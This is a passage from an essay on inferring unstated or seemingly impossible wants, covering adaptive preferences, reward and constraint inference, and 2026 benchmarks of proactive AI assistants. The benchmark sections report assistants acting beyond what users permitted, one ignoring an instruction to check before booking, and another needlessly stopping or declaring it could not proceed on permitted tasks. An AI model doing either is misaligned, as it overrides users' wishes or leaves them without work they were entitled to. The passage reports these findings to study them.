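
Breakey suggests that people who habitually run something down can drop their dislike quickly once they are able to have it, because they wanted it all along. So if the woman accepts the first invitation with obvious relief, she may have wanted to go all along. If she comes to enjoy the dinners only after several months, she may be relearning an old pleasure or acquiring a new one.

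Elster distinguishes two ways an adapted person may respond to new options. In readaptation, her wants change to fit the new situation, so she now loves dinners and looks down on quiet evenings. In release, she stops adapting her wants to what she can have. The clearest sign is that she starts to want things she still can't have, such as captions at the theatre or at her grandson's football matches. Someone who measures success by her satisfaction might mistake these unmet wants for failure.

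Her reaction if the captions stopped working would also be informative. If she goes straight back to saying that she never cared for dinners, her preferences are probably following her circumstances in both directions, and neither answer is a good guide to what she wants. If she misses the dinners, she has more likely learned something lasting about them. It would be cruel to take the captions away to find out, but her reaction could be observed if the device broke.

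Even a clear reversal doesn't prove that she had the want all along. Her friends may have given her extra attention, or she may have felt obliged to enjoy an expensive gift. The captions may also have introduced her to a kind of evening she had never liked before, in which case the offer created the want it seemed to reveal. Evidence about her past can help. If she gave dinners every month until her hearing began to fail, stopped, and started again once she could follow the conversation, an old want is the most likely explanation. It would be much harder to tell an old want from a new one if she had been deaf since birth, because there would be no earlier period to compare.

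If she still declines, that is some evidence that she doesn't want to go, and the evidence gets stronger each time she turns down a good offer. But people can also go on wanting something after they have lost the chance to have it. The friends she used to dine with may have died or moved away, and after ten years she may have built a life around other things that she would now have to give up.

The origin of a want matters less when what is wanted is plainly good for people. Nussbaum describes women in a village in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and, it seems, had felt no anger about it. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to demand water and electricity from local officials. It is hard to know whether the programme revived, revealed or created the want, but the women needed clean water in any case. Nobody needs dinner parties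 in the way they need clean water, so an observer who persuades the woman with hearing loss to go to one has a much weaker justification if the want turns out to be new.

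## Can an observer tell "does not want" from "cannot have"?

Offering the woman with hearing loss a dinner where she can follow the conversation would be a good test of whether she wants one, but somebody first has to suspect that she might. Until then, an observer has to rely on what she already does. Researchers in AI and robotics use the term reward inference for estimating what a person values from their choices, using a model of how they choose. The most common model shows why her refusals are poor evidence of what she wants, and why some other behaviour is much better evidence.

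### Choosing with some noise

People usually pick the option they like best, but they also make mistakes and act on whims. The noisy-choice model allows for this by making better options more likely without making them certain:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r_θ(c)) / Σ_{c'∈C} exp(β r_θ(c'))

C is the choice set and c is the option the person picks. θ is a hypothesis about what they value, and the reward r_θ(c) is how much c would be worth to them if θ were true. β measures how reliably they pick the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best option. The top of the fraction grows with the value of the chosen option, and the bottom adds up the same quantity for every option in C.

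The formula does not include options outside C. The value of such an option could change from terrible to wonderful without changing the probability of any choice, so choices alone cannot reveal it. An observer could estimate it by assuming that the missing option resembles things the person already chooses, much as Petrin's model valued cars by their size and power. But an observer could learn little about whether the woman would enjoy a table of eight from how much she enjoys tea with one friend.

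Suppose that β = 1 and an evening at home is worth 0 to her. The observer has two hypotheses. Either she likes company and would value a dinner with captions at +2, or she prefers quiet and would value it at −2. A dinner without captions is worth −2 to her in both cases, because she would miss the conversation in the first case and dislike the noise in the second.

If she has no captions, the chance that she stays at home on a given evening is 1/(1 + e^−2), or 88%, under either hypothesis. The chance that she stays at home ten evenings in a row is therefore 28% under both. An observer who started with even odds should still have even odds, however many evenings she stays at home.

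A second observer sees the same evenings as the first but wrongly assumes that all ten dinners had captions. On that assumption, someone who likes company would stay at home only 12% of the time, and someone who prefers quiet would do so 88% of the time. Each refusal therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers quiet by e², or about 7.4, and ten refusals multiply them by e²⁰, or about 485 million. This observer is almost certain that she prefers quiet.

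Now suppose that she once searched online for captioning apps, and that such a search is ten times likelier if she likes company.

| Evidence | Observer who knows she had no captions | Observer who assumes she had them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten refusals | Even odds | 485 million to 1 that she prefers quiet |
| Ten refusals and one search | 10 to 1 that she likes company | 48.5 million to 1 that she prefers quiet |

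The search is informative because she was choosing whether to look for captions, and looking is only worth the effort if she might want what she finds. So the value of an option she doesn't have can still affect what she does. The factor of ten is invented, though, and a real observer would struggle to estimate it. She might, for example, have been searching on behalf of a friend.

The second observer would need nine independent clues as strong as the search to change their mind. They would do better to question their assumption that she had captions, since someone who already had them would have little reason to look for them. Even slight doubt makes a large difference. Suppose a third observer is 99% sure that she had captions at every dinner, but allows a 1% chance that she never had them. If she likes company, she would almost never refuse ten times with captions, so her refusals would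 almost certainly mean that she had none. The odds that she prefers quiet are then about 100 to 1 instead of 485 million to 1, and the search would reduce them to 10 to 1.

### Getting the options wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. In one example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, but a shopper notices only the one with flashy packaging, which costs more and contains fewer peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

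The researchers tested five kinds of error in simulations. A simulated person chose a route across a grid with patches of lava. A robot used that route to infer how much the person minded lava and delay, then planned its own. The table shows the robot's average regret, which is how much worse its route was, by the person's true values, than that of a robot that knew the person's real options.

| Was the best option open to the person? | The robot's list of the person's options | Average regret |
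| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves out real options and adds false ones | −0.001 |
| No, it was only on the robot's list | Too long | 0.228 |
| No, it was only on the robot's list | Leaves out real options and adds false ones | 2.059 |

A negative figure means that the mistake happened to help. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the high average in the last row came from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst item on the robot's list, because the robot then infers that the person wants the opposite of what they actually want.

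The observer who assumed that every dinner had captions made this last kind of mistake, adding a captioned dinner that the woman did not have and leaving out the uncaptioned one that she did. For someone who likes company, staying at home was then the worse of the two listed options. Putting the uncaptioned dinner back would hardly help, because both hypotheses give it the same value. Ten refusals would still make the odds about 185 million to 1 that she prefers quiet.

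Freedman and colleagues also tested an error closer to the case of a person who never imagines an option. Their simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so never thought of one that avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed that the person had considered this route and rejected it, and its regret was 0.666. The test used a single grid and an invented bias, but people often overlook options in the same way.

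Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, since a longer list is less likely to leave out a real one. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee, but the controls are difficult and the user spills some. A robot that assumes the user could have made any movement will conclude that they wanted to spill it.

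Jonnavittula and Losey assumed that a person always chooses their best available option. They proved that a robot can become certain of the wrong goal if it assumes the person has more options than they do, but at worst learns nothing if it assumes they have fewer. It learns nothing when it assumes the person had only the option they chose, because that choice is then equally likely whatever the person values.

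I think this is the better advice for infeasible wants. In the simulations, a longer list was roughly harmless when the person's best option was available to them. With an infeasible want, the best option is unavailable, and a longer list may add something the person lacks. However, a short list may lead the observer to ignore real evidence. If the woman had good captions and still stayed at home ten times, she probably does prefer quiet.

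The robot also can't wait for people to show what they can do, because they are trying to show what they want. Suppose a user can either tilt the cup or turn it upside down, and β is 5. Jonnavittula and Losey calculated that even after 50 demonstrations, there is at most a 29% chance that the user will have turned it upside down.

One experimental robot compares what its user did with similar or simpler movements, such as the same movement with small errors or with fewer joystick commands. If the user is moving a cup of coffee and these alternatives would have spilled more, the robot infers that the user was trying to keep the cup upright. In a study with ten students and three tasks, this robot came closer to the intended goals than one that assumed the students could have made any movement. However, the experimenters had chosen tasks that the students couldn't demonstrate properly. If a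 user really did want the cup slightly tilted, the robot might "correct" a movement that was already right. The method also needs an attempt to work from, so it couldn't tell whether someone who stays at home wants to go out to dinner.

A robot can also learn about a person's abilities and goals at the same time. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, had people play a shopping game with a robot. Only the person knew the shopping list. They couldn't pick up one of the items on it, a corrosive cleaning agent, but they could signal that they wanted an item and couldn't pick it up. In an analysis of 24 people, a robot that learned what its partner could do scored higher over the last three of five rounds than one that tried to infer only the goal. The higher-scoring robot also taught people about its own limits, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from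 understanding its partner's. Outside a game, people seldom have such an easy way to signal a want they can't satisfy, and someone who is embarrassed may not use one.

### The truck that was not there

People who go out of their way to check whether they can have something sometimes reveal that they want it, even if it turns out to be unavailable. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed people simple animations of a student looking for lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck sometimes visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck from the office. He walks past it and round a building to look at the other spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

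The 16 participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although it was nowhere on campus. He would have stopped at the first truck if he had liked Korean food best, or stayed at the second if he had liked Lebanese food best.

Baker and colleagues built a model that makes the same inference. For each of many combinations of what the student might want and what he might believe about the trucks, it calculates how likely he would be to walk the route he did, given that every step takes a little effort. It then gives more weight to the combinations that make the route likely. A version in which the student always knows where the trucks are cannot explain his route, because he would have no reason to look.

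The effort someone puts into checking for something sets a lower limit on how much they want it, but the limit depends on how likely they think they are to find it. Suppose the student loses one point for each step, and the far spot is eight steps beyond the Korean truck and holds either the Mexican truck or nothing. A successful trip takes eight extra steps, and a wasted one takes sixteen because he has to walk back. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that the Mexican truck is there, the trip is worthwhile if he values Mexican food at least 12 points more than Korean. At 50% the figure is 24 points, and at 20% it is 72. The same walk could therefore reflect only a mild preference if he was confident of finding the truck, but would suggest a strong one if he was doubtful.

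*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) describes the same difficulty with a man called Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may only have come to use the returns box.

The student in the food-truck study was an animated figure with no real desires, so the experiment could test only whether the model's judgements match people's, not whether they are right. Participants also knew that there were only three trucks to consider. An observer who had never heard of the Mexican truck might have concluded that the student was indecisive. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind* notes that the model has succeeded in constrained settings, with a limited set of possible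 desires and beliefs.

People also need to think an option might be available before they will make an effort to check. The student went to look because he thought the truck might be there. If the woman with hearing loss is sure that nothing could help her follow a conversation, she won't search for captions, however much she would like to go to the dinners.

### Attempts that fail

A failed attempt is often clearer evidence than a check, because it shows what the person was trying to do. Even infants can use this kind of evidence. In 2006, the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 infants aged 18 months. In one task, an adult hanging up washing dropped a clothes peg and reached for it without success. In a comparison version, the adult threw the peg down on purpose. The peg ended up on the floor in both versions, but infants handed it back more often when the adult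 was trying to reach it. Across all the tasks, 22 of the 24 infants helped at least once.

The standard noisy-choice model can do badly at telling these apart, because it assumes that people know where their actions will lead. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues tested it in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) with a maze game in which a player tries to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one game, the player opened the first of two doors to the red gem before collecting the other keys, and so got stuck.

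As soon as the first door opened, the 18 people watching were confident that the player wanted the red gem, although they knew that the player would never reach it. At that moment, the standard model lowered its probability for the red gem and raised it for the yellow one, the only gem that the player could still reach without a key. In effect, it treated the player's losing access to the red gem as evidence that the player did not want it.

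Alanqary and colleagues used a model that allows for poor planning, based on a method from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The method assumes that people plan a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again. It tracks many guesses at once, each combining a possible goal with part of a plan for reaching it. As the person moves, it gives more weight to guesses that fit their actions, and extends each plan only when necessary.

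In the gem game, this method's top guess was right 74% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight human observers, compared with 0.51 for a standard method. Most of the test games came from simulated players who planned in the way the method assumes, which made the task easier. But in games played by five real people, its top guess was right 79% of the time by three-quarters of the way through.

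Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that machines must not treat a person's failure to reach a goal as evidence that the person never wanted it. Their method can avoid this mistake in games where the observer has a complete list of possible goals. The longest list they tested had 20 goals, and they acknowledge that people can pursue infinitely many. A method of this kind can recognise a failed attempt to reach a goal on its list, but it can't identify a goal that the list leaves out.

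The order of events matters too, because people who fail repeatedly tend to stop trying. In her first year of hearing loss, the woman might ask friends to turn the music down, change seats twice in an evening and buy a better hearing aid. If none of this helps, she may stop going. An observer with only the following year's records will see ten refusals and no attempts.

The signs an observer might see also depend on why she doesn't ask for captions. The table below lists plausible signs for each of the five reasons for silence, based on the logic of these experiments rather than on observations of people with hearing loss.

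| Why she does not ask | What an observer might see |
| --- | --- |
| She has never imagined captions | Attempts to solve the problem in other ways, such as choosing a seat by the wall |
| She thinks they don't work or cost too much | An old search or a question about prices, then nothing |
| She cannot say what is wrong | Dinners that she accepts and leaves early |
| She is embarrassed | Private searches that she never mentions |
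| She has given up | Attempts years ago and none since |

Each sign could have another explanation. A woman who leaves early might have a bus to catch, and one who sits by the wall might feel the cold. Several different signs are better evidence than one sign repeated, because a single explanation could account for ten early departures.

### Looking for the obstacle

An observer can ask what is stopping someone instead of what they want. Children can do this by the age of five or six. In 2015, the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed children two puppets, one of which preferred cookies and the other crackers. When the cookies were on a high box and the crackers on a low one, both puppets took crackers. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children tended to choose the one that preferred cookies. They could tell the puppets apart only because they already knew what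 each one liked.

Constraint inference uses the same reasoning. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start with a model of what people would do if nothing were in their way. They then look for an obstacle that would rule out as many expected routes as possible without ruling out any that somebody actually took. They repeat this, adding one obstacle at a time, until another would explain little more.

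In a test of this method, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The method first learned which routes people prefer from recordings of people walking without the obstacle. It then correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, but also inferred three small ones that did not exist.

Such false obstacles are hard to avoid, because we could "explain" any behaviour by supposing that everything the person did not do was impossible. Scobee and Sastry therefore require each extra obstacle to meet a threshold. Their method also assumes that nobody ever gets past an obstacle. If the woman struggled through a single dinner last Christmas, the method could no longer treat dinners as impossible for her.

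The method can also miss real obstacles. In a simulated test, it failed to detect that one diagonal move was impossible, because hardly anyone would have wanted to make it. In general, the method finds an obstacle only where the observer already expects people to go, which limits its use for unarticulated demand. An observer who assumes that older women like quiet evenings will see nothing odd about this woman's refusals and won't look for an obstacle.

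*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that different combinations of wants and constraints can produce the same behaviour. Methods for inferring constraints therefore usually assume that the observer already knows what the person wants. But methods for inferring wants (reward inference) need to know the person's constraints, so an observer who knows neither cannot work them out by combining the two methods.

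Changing the circumstances can help an observer tell the two apart. In an example adapted from Liu and colleagues, a walker always takes a longer route worth 9 to them instead of a direct route worth 10. Perhaps something blocks the direct route, or perhaps the walker dislikes it enough to lower its value to 8.5. Both explanations fit the walker's choice while the longer route is worth 9. If the longer route's value falls to 8, a walker who mildly dislikes the direct route will switch to it, but a walker who can't use it won't.

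Suppose a man always buys coffee from a kiosk on the ground floor and never from the café upstairs. If the kiosk's coffee becomes dreadful and he keeps drinking it, he may be unable to climb the stairs, or he may detest the café. Making someone's usual option worse can rule out a mild dislike of the alternative, but it cannot distinguish a very strong dislike from an obstacle.

### Comparing people who do not face the obstacle

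Scobee and Sastry could learn what people want because they had recordings of people walking with no obstacle in the way. For the woman with hearing loss, the best equivalent is a record of her life before her hearing failed. Without one, the observer could look at similar people who hear well.

Suppose the observer finds 100 women of her age who hear well and have similar backgrounds, and 75 of them like group dinners. The observer could start with odds of 3 to 1 that she likes company, instead of even odds. The ten refusals would leave these odds unchanged, and the search for captioning apps would raise them to 30 to 1.

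This is useful because the refusals provide no such estimate, but the comparison could mislead because people who lose their hearing may already differ from those who don't. Some spent decades in noisy jobs, for example, and may have less money for restaurants. The observer can match people only on characteristics that someone has recorded.

Hearing loss may also have changed what she wants. The 100 women show what she might have wanted if she had never lost her hearing, which could differ from what she would want now if she had captions. Treating their tastes as her real ones would dismiss her contentment in the way Barnes criticises. The comparison also can't show whether she is like the 25 women who don't like group dinners.

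Women with the same hearing loss who already use captions would be closer to her in some ways. But they chose to get captions, perhaps because they missed company more than she does. If a charity had too few devices for everyone and gave them out by lottery, researchers could avoid this problem by comparing the winners with the losers. They could use the number of people who go to more dinners when they have captions as a starting estimate for her.

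All these comparisons need people who already have the option. Hearing people can follow dinner conversations, so we at least know that many people enjoy them. In 2006, nobody outside a few companies and laboratories had used anything like a modern touchscreen phone, so an observer estimating how many people would like one had almost no users to compare them with.

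## How well do present AI systems recognise needs nobody has stated?

In the food-truck and gem-game experiments, the observer chose from a short list of possible goals supplied by the researchers. A language model doesn't need a list, because it can draw on what its training data contains about why people behave as they do. In 2026, several research groups tested how well such models recognise needs that nobody has stated. Most used simulated people, but one watched what real people did on their computers.

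### From screenshots to motives

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, describe a way to turn records of what someone does into guesses about why they do it. Their software takes screenshots as a person types and clicks, and an AI model describes what the person was doing in each one. A second model then searches the day's descriptions for recurring patterns or actions that seem to conflict, and suggests a motive that would explain each. Finally, it compares the motives suggested for different days to look for broader ones.

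One action can support several guesses. If someone handles several administrative tasks at once and also volunteers for extra lab work, they may tend to overcommit. If they do the same administrative tasks while more important work piles up, they may be procrastinating.

In the first test, nine people let the software record their screens for at least four days. They then rated statements about themselves, half generated by behaviour latticing and half by an earlier method that mostly reports facts. For example, the earlier method reported that one participant was applying for PhDs, while behaviour latticing suggested that she was decisive when helping others but avoided decisions about her own career.

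Nine participants gave 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to +3. On whether a statement revealed something important about who they were, the new method averaged 1.17 and the earlier one −0.37. On accuracy, the new method averaged 1.30 and the earlier one 1.72. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but a test with so few people could easily miss a real loss of accuracy. The question about importance also favoured statements about motives, because it was about who people are and "not just what I do". People often accept general remarks about their character as true, and mixing in statements about other participants would show how much of the agreement came from that.

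For the second test, Zhao and colleagues built an assistant called Dawn, which uses these guesses to decide what help to propose. For twelve new participants, Dawn inferred motives from three days of screenshots and identified current tasks from one further day. A comparison assistant had information about the tasks but not the motives. When one participant was writing a report on AI and social media, the comparison assistant proposed an outline. Dawn had inferred that she turned to social media when her work felt uncertain, so it proposed dividing the report into small steps with planned breaks.

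Participants rated 140 proposals for 35 tasks on a seven-point scale. Dawn's proposals scored 4.60 for addressing underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the comparison assistant's. Both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This is encouraging because Dawn's proposals were rated better at addressing underlying needs without being rated less useful. But participants were mostly rating descriptions of help. When the assistants carried out a sample of the proposals, they completed 72.2% of them, and the average quality was only 3.78 out of 7. The ratings also don't show whether the planned breaks would have helped the woman finish her report.

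One participant said that a proposal "articulated a vision that I didn't know I needed". The participant had already been trying to do the same thing by hand, which suggests that Dawn found an existing want rather than created one.

The system unsettled another participant by treating the conflict between his research and his time cooking with friends as a problem. He began to wonder, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" On reflection, he agreed that the two activities competed for his time but not that this was bad. Screenshots can show how someone divides an evening, but they may look the same whether he loves cooking or is avoiding his research. The system had added a judgement about how he ought to spend his time, which raises the problem of paternalism.

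The short observation period caused other mistakes. One woman's screenshots came from her spring break, and she felt some statements described who she was that week rather than who she usually is.

### What a request leaves out

An assistant has an easier job when someone asks for help but leaves out part of what they need. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 such requests, using a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can share a podcast, with one earbud each. The phone is set to send different sound to each ear and to make the right side much louder, so the model passes only if it connects the AirPods, fixes both settings and leaves the podcast playing.

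The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. On average, it met 72.7% of the requirements in each scenario, which means many of its failures were partial. Models often failed because they acted without checking the settings or the calendar, which held the information they needed.

The 48.3% does not measure how often everyday requests go wrong, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and another passed, which removed the easiest and the hardest cases. The tested models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. The tested models also could not ask the user questions. That hardly matters in the AirPods scenario, since anyone sharing a podcast wants to hear it. But if a user asks an assistant to delete old documents, a question may be the best way to find out which ones still matter.

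Sometimes a complete request stands in for a different one. Someone who asks "Where is Lin Wei?" may really want to know whether she is free to talk. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant on such questions in a simulated town with five characters. The assistant can see where Lin Wei is, but must use a tool to find out whether she is busy or what mood she is in. Before using any tools, it estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the literal question is from what the user needs. The higher the estimate, the more look-ups it is allowed, up to three.

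An AI judge scored the answers to 100 questions from 0 to 1 for how well they met the hidden need. AURA averaged 0.804, compared with 0.733 for an assistant that had the same tools but did not first estimate the user's intent. An assistant without tools scored 0.223. The benefit of estimating intent varied with the kind of question:

| What the user really wanted to know about | Change in score from estimating intent |
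| --- | --- |
| Whether someone is available | +0.29 |
| Whether something is appropriate | +0.11 |
| Someone's mood | +0.07 |
| What one character believes about another | −0.02 |
| A hidden goal | −0.09 |

The fall of 0.02 could be chance, but the fall of 0.09 probably was not. In one failure on a hidden-goal question, the assistant used all its look-ups on one character and missed what the user wanted. In a pilot with 25 questions, however, estimating intent raised scores on hidden goals from 0.69 to 0.81, so the harm may depend on the particular questions.

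AURA was better at recognising that it should look further than at choosing where to look. Li and colleagues tested a version that kept the limit on look-ups but ignored AURA's suggestions about which tools to use. This version scored 0.827, slightly better than the full system. AURA also tended to help less on questions where it had estimated a larger gap between what the user said and what they needed, so its estimate was a poor guide to how much looking further would help.

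GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the answers, so it may have favoured its own style. Eight people compared AURA's answers with those of the assistant that did not estimate intent. They had no clear overall preference, but rated AURA lower for factual accuracy and disliked that its answers were nearly twice as long. Li and colleagues also found no benefit on other tests where the assistant's tools could not reach the hidden information.

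Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, define a need as a piece of information that a task requires. In their main example, a customer wants to change the boots in an order to size 8 but doesn't know the order number or which email address she used. One assistant asks for these details sixteen times and never changes the boots. Another finds her account from her name and ZIP code, then the order, then the size-8 boots. A need graph records these steps, with an arrow from one piece of information to another if the assistant must find the first before it can identify the second.

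To train a model to do this, the researchers paused a search partway through, tried eight possible questions and continued the search from each one. They then trained the model to prefer questions that led sooner to the answer or the necessary evidence. On the problems with the longest chains of steps, the trained model found 89.5% of the required evidence, compared with 78.3% for the same model without the training after the same number of questions. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model that had none of this training, did slightly better than the trained one.

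In a simulated shop, the training raised the share of tasks completed from about 12% to about 33%. That is a large improvement, but the test had only 25 tasks and the customers were simulated. On the question sets, finding more evidence did not detectably improve the final answers.

Two people also judged some of the possible questions. They agreed 88% of the time on whether a question addressed an unstated need, but only 68% of the time on which of two questions was better. People can evidently agree that a need is unstated and still disagree about whether to pursue it first.

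The customer had already asked for the same boots in size 8. A need graph sets out what an assistant must discover to get them for her. It would not reveal that she would prefer a wider boot if the shop sold one.

### Offering help without a request

An assistant that helps without being asked has to decide when to act as well as recognise the need. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios about 50 invented people. In each scenario, four to six events arrive through apps such as email and a calendar. Together they point to something missing for a future plan, an activity that has stopped, a possible loss or an optional benefit. At a given moment, the assistant can search the person's files and then take one action or do nothing. For example, it might find that someone with an upcoming trip lacks supplies. A reminder could then be appropriate even if the assistant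 has no permission to buy anything.

Twenty people judged 8,000 responses from ten models. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 72.88% of the time, and the worst, GPT-OSS-20B, did so 30.38% of the time. Of the 3,575 responses that the judges rejected, 61.20% came too early or did more than the evidence justified or the person had permitted. Only about 6% were rejected because the assistant did nothing when it should have helped.

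In one scenario, a stored permission allowed the assistant to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". One model read the permission and sent exactly those words, and the judge accepted the message. Another model also read the permission but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the judge rejected its message as excessive.

Choosing when to do nothing made a large difference to the results. Gemini 3.8 Flash took no action in 30% of its responses, and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 4%. At the moments used to test both, the older model intervened more often, and its share of acceptable responses was almost 15 percentage points lower. Gemini 3.8 Flash usually investigated before holding back, running an average of about 17 commands to look for information in the cases where the judges approved of its inaction.

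The 61.20% partly reflects how Pei and colleagues built the scenarios. Each had to include a moment when help would be too early, so the figure does not measure how often assistants overstep in ordinary life. However, each scenario also had to include a moment when help would be too late, and early help was still almost three times as common as late help. A more serious problem is that only one person judged each response, on behalf of a fictional user. Some real users would welcome a reminder that others would find intrusive.

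*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants in a simulated company with six months of emails, chats, meetings, documents and business records. The assistant reads one employee's workspace as it stood on a given day, lists the tasks the employee still has to do, and tries to complete them. A program scores the results by checking what has changed, such as whether an email reached the right people. A task the assistant never finds scores zero.

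The researchers tested 17 models on 120 tasks, and overall scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 95% of the tasks, while the weakest, Claude Haiku 4.5, found about half. The strongest models lost most of their marks in carrying out the tasks rather than in finding them. GPT-6.1 Sol found 99% of the tasks but scored only 0.54 overall. It stopped to ask for guidance, or reported that it could not proceed, on 41% of the tasks it attempted.

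Across all runs, the assistants listed 1,663 tasks the employee did not need to do. Someone had already dealt with 60% of these, and another 28% were requests to a colleague. So an assistant can be good at spotting requests and still create unnecessary work.

Finding 99% of the tasks is impressive, but it isn't evidence that a model can detect unspoken wants. For example, a manager who emails an employee to ask for a report by Friday has stated a need, just not to the assistant. The scoring also counted stopping to ask as a failure, because the assistant already had permission to make any change. In HALO, by contrast, the most common fault was acting too early or going too far. An assistant could do well on one test and badly on the other, so neither score alone shows whether it balances asking and acting well.

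*Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu et al., 2026) tests whether an assistant can use the time between messages to prepare for what the user will want next. In each of the 200 scenarios in its test, ProActEval, a simulated user has an ordered list of things it needs to know, some of which become predictable once it has asked about others. The user skips any question the assistant has already answered. Preparing ahead reduced the average number of turns needed to finish from 8.11 to 6.91.

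In this test, a correct guess saves time because the user was always going to ask the question, whereas real people often change their minds or lose interest. The test measures how well an assistant anticipates a request, not how well it finds a want that would otherwise have gone unsaid.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) introduces a longer test, Proactivity-Gym. It has ten scenarios, each lasting 7 to 10 simulated days, with users who differ in how much they let the assistant do alone. The researchers tested 23 combinations of AI models and the software that runs them. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 65.1 out of 100 for recognising needs and doing useful work. This score also includes credit for fulfilling explicit requests, so it does not measure unstated needs alone. The same model matched the user's preferred degree of independence only 52.4% of the time.

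AI judges still rated the leading models highly on several aspects of trust, but people reacted differently. Oh and colleagues asked 30 people to read accounts of assistants at work and rate how much they would trust them. In one account, the user tells the assistant always to check before adding anything to the calendar. The assistant later books a study session correctly and at a free time, but doesn't check first. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an assistant that had respected the user's wishes began to ignore them, but rose by only 1.27 points when an assistant began to respect them.

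The participants were reading about somebody else's assistant, and they might be more forgiving of one they had found useful for months. But the AI judges were relatively insensitive to a fault that people cared about, which is a good reason to be cautious about the other tests that rely on simulated users or AI judges.

### What the studies count as a need

These studies all concern things people have not asked the assistant for, but they differ in how they define a need and in who decided what counted as one.

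| Study | What counts as an unstated need | Who or what decided that it was one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | A motive behind what someone does on a computer | An AI model guessed and participants rated the guess |
| Sirdeshmukh and Wetter | A condition that a request leaves out | AI-generated scenarios that experts revised |
| Li and colleagues | A different question behind the literal one | The researchers |
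| Levy and colleagues | Information required to finish a task | The solution steps in existing question sets |
| Pei and colleagues | A missing item, an obstacle, a risk or an opportunity | AI-generated scenarios that people checked |
| Chen and colleagues | A request waiting in someone's workspace | The simulated company's records |
| Hu and colleagues | Something the user will ask about later | The script for the simulated user |
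| Oh and colleagues | Useful work that the user has not requested | The researchers' scenarios |

Only Zhao and colleagues started with the lives of real people. In the other studies, the need came from a designer, a program or a question set. This makes the answers easier to mark, but designers normally leave clues they expect an assistant to find, while real people may leave none. The scores therefore do not measure the proportion of people's unstated wants that an assistant would recognise.

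Asking real participants to rate the guesses avoids this problem, because they know more than an outside judge about what they want. But they rate a proposal after reading it, and an appealing description can give them a want they did not have before. Researchers could check for this by recording what participants want before showing them any proposals.

In all eight studies, the assistant was meant to help by using tools it already had. Dawn could search the web and read and change files and calendars, and its instructions limited it to proposals it could carry out. Pei and colleagues told their AI reviewer to reject any scenario in which no help was feasible. These rules are sensible for testing an assistant, but they exclude infeasible wants. Some of Dawn's participants had not thought of using AI for a particular task, which resembles the case of the unimagined option, but none of the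 eight studies tests whether a system can recognise a want that the person had thought impossible to satisfy.

### Testing for a want that someone thought impossible

Such a test would need something that participants believe is out of reach but researchers can provide. Suppose researchers have captions that work well at a table of eight. They recruit 200 people with hearing loss who seldom go to group dinners and don't think anything could help them follow the conversation. Before anyone mentions captions, an interviewer asks each person which social occasions they used to enjoy, what they have tried and what they miss. The researchers don't give these answers to the AI system.

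The system would be given only ordinary records that participants had agreed to share, such as calendars and searches. For each person, it would estimate the chance that they would choose to go to group dinners if they could follow the conversation. The researchers would then offer everyone a fair trial of the captions, including people the system predicted would not be interested. If they offered the captions only to the people it had picked, they would never discover the wants it had missed.

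Suppose that 60 of the 200 people are still going to dinners six months later, and that the system had picked 80 people, including 45 of those 60. It found 75% of the people who wanted the dinners, and 56% of its picks were right. Picking 80 people at random would have found about 24 of the 60, and only 30% of the picks would have been right.

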